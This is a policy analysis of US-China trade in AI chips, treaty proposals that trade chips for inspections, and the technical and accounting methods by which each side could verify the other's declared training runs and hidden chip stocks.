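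Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but Beijing had its own approval system. Chinese officials told several companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a July report in The Information that AsiaOne summarises. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of the Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved. Hong Kong, where most of the licensed chips had to stay, does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

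Chinese companies wanted far more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, or about four times the $25,000 assumed earlier for a licensed H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that export rules allow, worth more than $35 billion in total at list price.

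Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to China and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

### What the two episodes can tell us

The most useful evidence is the gap between what Chinese companies would pay for and what their government would let them buy. S, the value of the extra chips, depends on Beijing's view. Each imported chip may take an order from Huawei and keep Chinese engineers working with Nvidia's software, which matters to Beijing but which ByteDance can ignore. Chips supplied under a treaty would have the same drawback, so street prices overstate S, perhaps by a lot.

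The permits for training, however, suggest that Beijing worries more about dependence than about spying, at least for private companies. Training a leading model is sensitive work, so an official who believed that H200s contained working back doors would be unlikely to allow them there first. Beijing seems to have allowed them because Chinese chips are weakest at training, which suggests that it will accept some dependence where it has no good substitute.

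Neither refusal shows how Beijing would respond to a treaty. The H200 offer did not include B, the value of verified American restraint, which might matter more to China than the chips.

### Three proposals

Several writers have designed such a bargain. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the Secure Chips Agreement. A year earlier, O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) had suggested a similar club led by the United States and its allies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is a full draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

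| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members get** | Permission to import large numbers of leading chips | Leading chips and software, plus a share of AI's benefits | Permission to own, trade and make AI chips under supervision |
| **What inspectors check** | Safety rules for large training runs, chip registries and suppliers | How well each member regulates its AI developers | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and what it computes |
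| **What a state loses by leaving or cheating** | New chips, until it complies again | Membership, and with it leading hardware and software | The right to hold such chips, with force as a last resort |
| **Do inspectors check the suppliers?** | Yes, but probably on behalf of allies only | Yes, including through reviews by other members | Yes, and the United States and China also check each other |

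Belfield would build the Secure Chips Agreement in stages. Suppliers would first keep a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits and security features in the chips would follow. After these steps, members would refuse large exports to any state that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety standards.

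Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is the likelier outcome. He answers the objection that this would antagonise Beijing by arguing that existing controls cut off all access to advanced chips, whereas the agreement would give China a way to regain it. That argument was stronger in July 2025 than it is now, because Washington has since begun to license H200 exports to China without inspecting data centres. Washington would have to withdraw that easier offer before China had much reason to accept inspection.

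Chips for Peace has a similar problem with timing. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open, but warns that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, the plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". Washington would then have more reason to invite China in, but the chips it could offer would be worth less to China.

The plan also depends on governments regulating their own companies in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledges that this assumption may fail if states start developing advanced AI themselves. The rewards, such as subsidised access to models and help building expertise, are aimed mainly at countries that would otherwise gain little from AI, so they are less relevant to China.

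MIRI's draft treaty would require much more of its members and give them more in return. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips, and move it into a monitored site. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips. The treaty's technical body would share everything it learned with the US and Chinese governments, which would also run their own verification.

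Under the treaty, members would need approval for each transfer of chips. The drafters would normally allow sales between members, but they would be stricter about chipmaking machines, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could not legally get chips from members, and members could take "Protective Actions", which could be pre-emptive, against a state whose work threatened to produce superintelligence. China would therefore be opening its data centres to keep its own AI industry lawful and to see inside America's, rather than to get a shipment of chips.

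This makes B in the participation condition far larger than in the other two proposals, but it also makes F, the progress each side gives up, very large. The drafters accept that neither government has the political will for it yet. The inspections also have a weak point, because a challenge inspection of a suspected site needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious.

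### Who takes the first risk?

Any of these bargains has to address China's fear of opening its data centres and then losing the chips, and the United States' fear of delivering the chips and then losing the inspections.

China has reason to doubt an American promise after Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a president or Congress ends the supply, the chance that it lasts three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. In the earlier example, China joined only if it thought it had at least a 75 percent chance of receiving the chips, so it would refuse a deal that had to last three years to be worthwhile.

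The supplier's fear is just as reasonable, because nobody can take back a delivered chip. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the computing power it had received. At the speed assumed earlier, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could perform 10^27 operations in about seven weeks.

Belfield's partial answer is that leading chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon overtake them. A state that leaves can keep its old chips but will fall behind. This works well while everyone is racing, but less well under a treaty that limits training, because the largest permitted run stops growing and old chips stay useful for longer. A state could break a fixed limit with older chips if it had enough of them.

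Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce what each side stands to lose at any one time. But a single instalment of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a limit of 10^25 operations in three days, so the supplier would still need inspectors wherever the chips were installed. The supplier could also sell chips with the renewable licences described earlier, which would protect it if the buyer left the agreement. But these licences are a form of the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator complained about, and they would give Washington another way to break its promise. A licence that covered chips in both countries and needed both governments' approval would be fairer, but it would let Beijing switch off American data centres, which Washington would surely resist.

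### Does pressure make a deal more likely?

American officials have justified the controls as a way to keep China behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". An offer to supply chips in return for inspections would need a different argument, that both countries are safer when each can check the other. After hearing the first argument for several years, Chinese officials could easily see inspections as another way to preserve the lead.

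Defenders of pressure can reply that a country with all the chips it wants has no reason to admit inspectors. Belfield argues similarly that once a denial regime exists, states have an incentive to join it to keep their access, even if they initially disagreed with it.

The Cold War offers some support. In 1979 NATO decided to place new American missiles in Europe and, at the same time, offered Moscow talks on limiting them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but they returned in 1985, and the talks produced the INF Treaty and its inspections in 1987. The pressure may have helped, but the Soviet Union also had a new leader. It was just as important that Moscow knew the United States would destroy its own missiles and admit Soviet inspectors in return.

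The chip controls put pressure on China, but Washington has not publicly said what inspections would lead it to lift them, so China cannot earn relief by accepting inspectors. The controls have led to bargaining over tariffs, magnets and export licences, but not over inspections. They have also led Chinese companies to buy more from Huawei. The argument that pressure can win China's consent is therefore largely untested, and each year without an offer makes pressure less likely to work.

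Chatham House doubts that chips give much bargaining power. It points to widespread smuggling through third countries, and to developers such as DeepSeek, which used its hardware efficiently to build a highly competitive model for far less money than its American rivals. It also argues that countries will gain more from AI by adopting it quickly than by building the best model. It would combine export controls with limits on training, restrictions on who can use powerful models, and checks on cloud customers.

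This is a strong case against relying on chips to hold China back, but a less complete one against trading them. A chip still has value when software is efficient, and may be worth more because its owner can do more with it. If smuggling met most of the demand, the price of an H200 server would probably not have tripled in a year. Chatham House's argument that no chokepoint is permanent is stronger. A bargain that depends on chips has to give China some other reason to stay once it can make its own.

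### Rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earth metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric vehicles and missiles. The resulting magnet shortage led Ford to shut a Chicago car plant for a week in May.

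In October China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths and some processing technology. For the first time, the controls applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule applies to chips made in Taiwan. China's commerce ministry said it would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with potential military uses. If the ministry had enforced the controls, foreign chipmakers and their suppliers would have needed Beijing's permission for some of their materials.

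After trade talks with Washington, China suspended the October controls for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Rift. The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which covers companies owned by listed organisations, ends the same day. The April licensing rules remain in force. China has also suspended until 27 January its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but its ban on sales to the American military still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

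Washington cannot tighten chip controls without risking its own supplies, which weakens American leverage. Cutting off chips also takes effect more slowly than cutting off magnets, because chips already in a data centre keep running for years after exports stop, while a factory that runs out of magnets has to close.

But rare earths could also make a chip deal more credible. If Washington stopped supplying chips while China was complying, Beijing could withhold rare earths. That threat would raise q, the probability in the participation condition that the supplier keeps its word, without requiring either side to trust the other's intentions. The matching January deadlines suggest that the two governments already deal with each other this way. However, their current promises last only two months at a time, and inspectors would need years of dependable access. Rare earths would also lose their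 value as a guarantee if other countries built enough refineries and magnet plants.

### What have Chinese officials and scholars said?

Chinese officials have said much more about export controls than about inspection. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A Secure Chips Agreement without China would fit that description closely. MIRI's draft agreement might not, because China would help run it. Other countries could still make the same complaint about either agreement.

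Chinese commentators describe their country's controls more gently. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Global Times that the latest suspension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility within the existing consultation framework". He said China's controls protect national security and help prevent wider instability. American officials defend their chip controls in much the same way, but neither government accepts the other's defence.

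The negotiations on a full nuclear test ban in the 1990s give a better idea of how China bargains over inspection. China accepted on-site inspections in principle but wanted them to be hard to start. It objected to states using their own intelligence to justify a request, and it wanted two-thirds of the treaty's council to approve each one. The negotiators settled on 30 votes out of 51. China signed the treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it. In talks on AI, China might similarly accept inspectors in principle and then fight over who can send them, how often and on what evidence. It would probably be comfortable with a council in which it had a veto, as in MIRI's draft.

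Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers in calling for work on verification methods that protect confidential information. The group suggested that states might eventually use these methods to check one another's declarations of large training runs. It does not represent the Chinese government and did not ask for chips in return.

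## What would let each side trust the other's evidence?

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing advanced AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Chinese officials could say the same about the United States, so if China let inspectors into its data centres, it would expect to check American ones too. It would need evidence of what the chips in American data centres are doing, and American companies designed those chips.

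### Why control over supply can make evidence harder to believe

A meter built into a chip has to convince a government that had no part in making it.

| Who designed the chip | Where it is | What China may fear | What the United States may fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | The chip leaves some training out of its reports | China learns more than it needs to |
| Nvidia | China | The chip spies on its owner or shuts down on command | The owner has tampered with the chip |
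| Huawei | China | The United States learns more than it needs to | The chip leaves some training out of its reports |

American control over supply helps to put meters into Nvidia chips in China, but it also creates the fear of back doors that the Chinese regulator voiced about the H20. That control does nothing to reassure China about Nvidia chips in the United States.

China could not settle its doubts by taking a chip apart. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it. An engineer can photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but the chip is then useless. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either, so finding nothing wrong with one chip does not show that the rest of the shipment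 is safe.

Testing a sample of chips still protects inspectors from false reports much better than it protects owners from espionage. Suppose inspectors destroy 300 chips chosen at random from 100,000, which would cost $7.5 million at the H200 price assumed earlier. If the maker altered 1 percent of the chips, and inspectors can recognise an altered one, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the maker altered only ten chips, the chance is about 3 percent. A state that wants to hide a large training run probably has to alter thousands of chips, but a spy may need only one altered chip inside a secure network.

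Inspectors would also need something to compare the samples with. The two governments could review the chip's design together, then check that the finished chips match it. But matching a scanned layout to the code that describes the design is an open problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Watching the chips being made might be more convincing, but it could expose the trade secrets of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Harack and colleagues expect those firms and their governments to resist.

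### Devices that both sides can inspect

Simpler devices outside the AI chip could do the checking instead. A device that records network traffic does not need the most advanced transistors. Inspectors can reliably image a single-layer chip made with an older process, and engineers from both countries could make the devices together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, much faster than a new feature could spread through the world's AI chips.

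One of these devices would sit on the cables between groups of AI chips. It would keep a full copy of the traffic for the data centre's owner and send the inspector a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string calculated from the data. The inspector cannot work out the data from the string. But if the owner later produces a file, the inspector can have the string recalculated from it. Changing even one character would give a different string, so the owner cannot substitute an altered record.

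Traffic within a group of chips may be too heavy to record, so the devices would go at the edge of each group, such as one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Traffic inside the group would go unrecorded, but this isn't a large gap for an agreement about big training runs. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, a rack working alone would need more than four years to perform 10^25 operations. A faster run would need more than one rack, and the racks would have to exchange data over the monitored cables unless the owner had hidden other cables or transmitters in the building. Inspectors would have to search for this hidden equipment, which is getting smaller.

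If neither government trusts the other's device, each could install its own, alongside a third from a neutral country. Harack and colleagues suggest this as a subject for research. All three devices would calculate a string from the same traffic, so a string altered by a rigged device would not match the others. Only the owner's device would keep the readable data.

Monitoring equipment can be used to spy. Someone who measures an AI chip's power draw 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip, even if it encrypts its work. Averaging the readings over longer periods avoids this danger but gives inspectors less detail.

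### A data centre that neither side controls

A commitment can show that a record is unaltered, but not whether the work it describes was legal. To check legality without reading the record, the two governments need computers they both trust. Lawfare describes the general technique, called privacy-preserving computation. One party runs an agreed program on its private data. The other sees only the result, but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data.

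Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for this work, preferably in a third country. Both governments would inspect and guard it, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The inspected side would bring encrypted records, and the inspecting side would bring tests, keeping some secret so that nobody could prepare a model to pass them. Each government might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if someone attacked the building.

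Construction could plausibly start immediately, but the main security problems have no publicly known solution. The building would hold records detailed enough to rebuild some of both countries' most valuable models, so the world's best intelligence agencies would have a strong motive to break in.

The neutral data centre needs AI chips of its own, which again raises the problem of untrusted chips. Harack and colleagues would use confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and proves which program is running. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, so China would have to believe that nobody had kept a copy. Nvidia did not intend the version in its H100-generation chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

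Disconnecting the building from outside networks would make it harder to get stolen data out, but also harder to monitor the building remotely. The two governments could also run each check on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so that no result depended on one country's hardware alone. They would then have to distinguish cheating from small numerical differences between the two chips' outputs.

Vaynman and Volpe predicted that states would refuse AI inspections, but they did not examine privacy-preserving technology, which Harack and colleagues offer as a reply. If the technology worked, it would lower C, the harm from disclosure, for both countries. C would not fall to zero, because inspectors would still learn some of the details about sites and chips that worry Daley.

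### Which layers survive if the chips cannot be trusted?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would make cheating harder. The third column below applies their analysis to chips that inspectors do not trust.

| Layer | How it works | With untrusted AI chips | Main weakness |
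|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Fails | Inspectors have to trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Can still work | Researchers have yet to show that traffic can rule out undeclared work |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other sensors help estimate total computing, and trusted computers re-run samples | Can still work | Code or data may be designed to fool the re-run |
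| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Can still work | A project may need only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Can still work | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Can still work | Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence |

Five layers of verification remain, but only network taps and sensors examine the computing directly. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready. However, an intelligence agency may have to withhold its best evidence to protect the source, which makes that evidence hard to use in a dispute.

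Some versions of the taps and sensors would work with existing chips, including insecure ones. But the strongest network taps need redesigned hardware next to the AI chip, so Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to help. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around all the hardware layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

### One declared training run

Suppose the agreement Daley described in War on the Rocks is in force and covers training runs above 10^25 operations. An American company declares a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. Chinese inspectors have to check the declaration.

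The procedure below mainly follows a proposal by Harack and colleagues. It also draws on work by Baker and colleagues and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). No existing system can carry out the whole procedure.

| Stage | What happens | What Chinese inspectors see | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Both sides check the building, install monitoring devices and set up cameras | The layout, chips and cables | The company's software and data |
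| Declaration | The company commits to a training plan covering its data, code, settings and starting point | The declared size of the run and a commitment to the plan | The plan itself |
| Training | The company saves snapshots of the model while devices record network traffic | A stream of commitments | The snapshots and the traffic |
| Re-running | Computers at the neutral data centre match the records to the commitments and repeat random sections of the run | Whether each section matches | The model, data and code, and China's secret tests |
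| Result | The computers report on compliance and erase the records | Whether the run followed the rules | Everything else in the records |

To repeat a section, the computers load a snapshot of the model, train it on the listed data and compare the result with the next snapshot. Repeating 1 percent of this run takes 10^24 operations, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 29 days. The cluster could therefore keep pace with a site 100 times its size.

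If the company divides its record into 10,000 sections and falsifies 5 percent of them, repeating 100 randomly chosen sections would expose it more than 99 percent of the time. If it falsified only ten sections, the chance of exposure would be about 10 percent. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because repeating a training step can give a slightly different answer even when nobody has cheated.

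Even if the record of the declared run is perfect, inspectors have to account for the rest of the site's capacity. If the company's records account for 90 percent of what the 100,000 chips could have done that month, the missing 10 percent is enough for a secret run of 10^25 operations. Over a year, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.8 percent to rule out a run of that size. Chips sit idle, break down and wait for data, so inspectors would need very good estimates of how much computing a site had done. Making those estimates may be harder than checking the declared run.

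If automatic checks left a serious doubt, the two governments could let a human assessor examine some of the records inside the neutral data centre and report only yes or no. Because an assessor's memory cannot be wiped, Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for a state or a leading AI company for some years afterwards. At the extreme, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, but Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases.

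American inspectors would follow the same procedure when a Chinese company declared a run. China would then rely on the neutral data centre both to protect its secrets and to provide evidence about the United States.

### How close are these designs to use?

| Design | Maturity | Stated timetable | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Existing technology | Immediate | Both states will let them in |
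| Network devices | Pilot systems | Perhaps several months to build and install | They can account for all large-scale computing |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal | Construction could start now | It can withstand attacks by states |
| Secure processor added to existing AI chips | Proposal | Under two years to design and test one version | States cannot tamper with it undetected |
| New features inside AI chips | Mostly proposals | Several years to spread | Both sides can trust the chip's maker |
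| Limits on links between groups of chips | Small changes to existing technology | None given | Large training runs need fast links |

Two estimates of how soon verification could be ready assume that governments make a serious effort. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor in under two years, and that most of the other methods they surveyed would need years of research. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their paper still warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location.

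On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo. Engineers are now testing parts of these verification systems. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes some of the work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the safeguards. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo gives no results for either project and has an interest in promoting the field. Its pilot also covers a single rack, which is far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips.

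States could use a cruder method if they wanted to ban large training runs but let companies keep serving users. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. Inspectors would not need to see code or trust the chips' reports. Suppose each group produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each. A link just fast enough to carry them would take about 58 days to send one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter.

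A determined cheat would compress the updates and exchange them less often. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes what it would take to be confident that checks on chips used only to run models would substantially slow secret training. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computing, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing data could carry a hidden message. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

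### What do researchers in both countries propose?

The closest thing to a joint view is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which twelve American, Chinese and European researchers published on 24 November. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They do not claim to have a system ready to adopt. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding practical ones that both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

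Shih and colleagues also look at how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. How they develop it may matter as much as which mechanism they choose, since China could distrust a network tap developed only by American engineers for the same reasons it distrusts an American chip.

Some Chinese researchers support similar tools for domestic use. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in August 2026, calls for tamper-evident records, third-party tests, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Dong addresses whether outsiders can believe an AI developer, which is an easier problem than whether rival governments can believe each other. But if Chinese companies adopted such tools for domestic reasons, foreign inspectors would have less new equipment to ask for.

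Developing the equipment together has a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites as a model, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could begin with a small cluster of Nvidia and Huawei chips that held no secrets, and American and Chinese teams could try to fool the monitoring devices. Harack and colleagues also suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a serious flaw.

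### Do these designs depend on American control of chip supply?

None of the methods for checking a declared run needs the United States and its allies to control the supply of AI chips. Network taps and sensors could be fitted to Huawei clusters as well as Nvidia ones, and China can make older types of chip for these devices on its own. Both governments would have to consent, open their buildings and let the other side's engineers examine the equipment.

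Some designs need help from chipmakers, but American control over Nvidia would not be enough to secure it. Confidential computing on Chinese chips, for example, would need Huawei's cooperation, and American inspectors would then have to trust a Huawei design.

Control over supply is more useful for finding chips than for checking what they compute. Scher and Thiergart want to track chips through the supply chain. They argue that export controls make this easier by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. China would still have to be one of them. They also suggest that strong export controls and very good security might preserve enough of an American lead to make international cooperation unnecessary, at least in the short term. In that case, control over supply would take the place of an agreement with China rather than help verify one.

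## Does concentrated supply make undeclared chips easier to find?

All the methods for checking a declared training run depend on inspectors knowing which chips exist. A state with 50,000 unreported chips could open every declared site to inspection and train in secret somewhere else. Concentrated supply helps verification most by making such chips easier to find. If only a few factories can make advanced chips, inspectors need to count new chips at only a few places. This would help even under a treaty that every party had joined willingly.

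### Why count chips instead of searching for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a search would have to find small sites as well as large ones. Sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together.

A good count would also shorten the search. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors follow every new chip from the fab to a monitored building, the hidden stock cannot grow. Inspectors then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise, they have to keep searching for as long as new chips escape.

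This depends on nobody being able to build a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think that is a safe assumption for leading AI chips today and probably for some years, because the fabs are so large and complex. It should hold in China as well as in Taiwan.

### How chip accounting works

Chip accounting compares the chips a state should have with the chips it has declared:

Expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

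Inspectors subtract the declared stock from the expected stock to get the number of chips they cannot account for. The figures below are invented.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Production during the year | + 400,000 |
| Imports | + 300,000 |
| Exports | − 20,000 |
| Scrapped chips | − 80,000 |
| **Expected stock** | **1,600,000** |
| Declared stock | 1,540,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **60,000** |

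A gap of 60,000 can arise without cheating. Some chips may be on a ship, or a company may have thrown away broken ones without recording it. The opening stock figure may also have been wrong, in which case the same gap will reappear every year until someone corrects the figure. A state could also hide chips without creating a gap by leaving them out of both its production figures and its declaration.

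Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Chips are easier to count in one respect, because they come in whole units that can carry serial numbers. But a state can move chips between buildings far more easily than it can move a reactor.

### Who has the records?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes two linked sets of records. In the first, chipmakers and fabs would report the number, specifications and sales of the advanced chips they make. The second would record each chip's movements, owners and declared use after manufacture. An international body would coordinate the reports and inspections.

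Firms outside China could supply much of the first set, but Chinese production has its own suppliers at almost every stage.

| Stage | Records outside China | Records in China | What the records can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | TSMC | SMIC | The largest number of chips that could exist |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | A second limit on chips that use this memory |
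| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Chinese packaging firms | The number of finished chips |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML and other toolmakers | Chinese toolmakers | A rough limit on a fab's capacity |
| Sales | Nvidia, AMD and server assemblers | Huawei and other chip designers | The first buyer |

Inspectors can check one firm's records against another's. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has eight stacks of HBM. Suppose memory makers deliver 8.4 million stacks for Blackwell chips, and the packaging firm reports 1 million finished chips. Those chips account for 8 million stacks. If the firm can show that it has 100,000 stacks in storage and scrapped 60,000, the other 240,000 are missing, enough for 30,000 chips. To hide those chips, the packaging firm would need the memory makers to falsify their records too.

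Epoch AI already does a version of this calculation from outside the factories. Its *AI Chip Components* converts estimates of chip production into the wafers, packaging and memory needed, then compares the results with estimates of total supply. Officials could use the same method to enforce current rules. American policy on H200 licences requires evidence that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, and the *AI chip components documentation* suggests testing that condition with these figures.

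Inspectors could start with very few sites. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. The notes recommend monitoring HBM production, processor fabrication and every later step, along with key tools such as EUV machines. They also say inspectors could recognise current AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM.

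That last test would miss half the AI chips Huawei is expected to make this year, because the Ascend 950PR probably does not use HBM. For the 950PR, the important count is the number of processors, and SMIC has those records.

### What do the 20.2 million "chips" measure?

The best public accounts of the world's AI chips come from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures to estimate how many chips have no known owner.

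| Owner | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| **Total** | **20.2 million** | |

These figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, roughly 25 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 14.3 million, or 71 percent of the total. Adding Epoch's estimates of 0.55 million for xAI and 0.85 million for the cloud company CoreWeave reproduces the 15.7 million figure.

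The unit used to measure a chip stock matters because inspectors count physical chips rather than computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. It also argues that the H20 may be better than the H100 at running trained models, so the conversion makes a large stock of useful chips look small. A treaty's accounts would need to list the number of chips of each type before converting them to a common unit.

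Epoch traced the 15.7 million H100-equivalents mostly by dividing the revenue of chip sellers such as Nvidia among buyers, using company statements and analysts' estimates of each buyer's share. It did not follow the chips themselves to their owners. This is a sensible way to study the industry, but errors that are small for that purpose can be large for a treaty. In April 2026 Epoch corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total, nearly as much as Epoch attributes to China.

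Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, so a chip owned by one of them may not be in the United States. Oracle's customers include ByteDance, so a chip that Epoch correctly assigns to an American company may be used by a Chinese one.

Some of the chips may not be in a data centre. Epoch roughly estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, depending on how long installation takes. The rest would have been with server assemblers, in transit or waiting for a building with enough power. An agreement would need a rule about who declares these chips. Otherwise, two states could each say that the other should declare a shipment.

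### How much could a 5 percent error hide?

If inspectors could count the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China to within 5 percent, their count could still be off by 56,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 56,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 hours, 10^25 in just over five days, and 10^27 in about 17 months. A 5 percent error might therefore be tolerable under the loosest training limits that treaty designers have proposed, but not under the strictest.

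| Undeclared cluster (H100-equivalents) | Size as a share of 1.12 million | How many such clusters fit into 56,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0014% | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 8.9% | None |

The smallest cluster in the table is the limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would require any larger group of chips to be in a monitored site. No realistic set of national accounts could detect a violation that small. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but even to detect those, the accounts would need an error well below 1 percent.

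Satellites seem to detect data centres reliably above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a state could divide 56,000 among eleven sites of about 5,000 each, which would be hard to detect from above. Scher and Thiergart's warning about distributed training applies to sites of about this size. Chip accounting limits the total a state could hide, and satellites limit how much it could hide at one site, but a state within both limits could still have a powerful distributed cluster.

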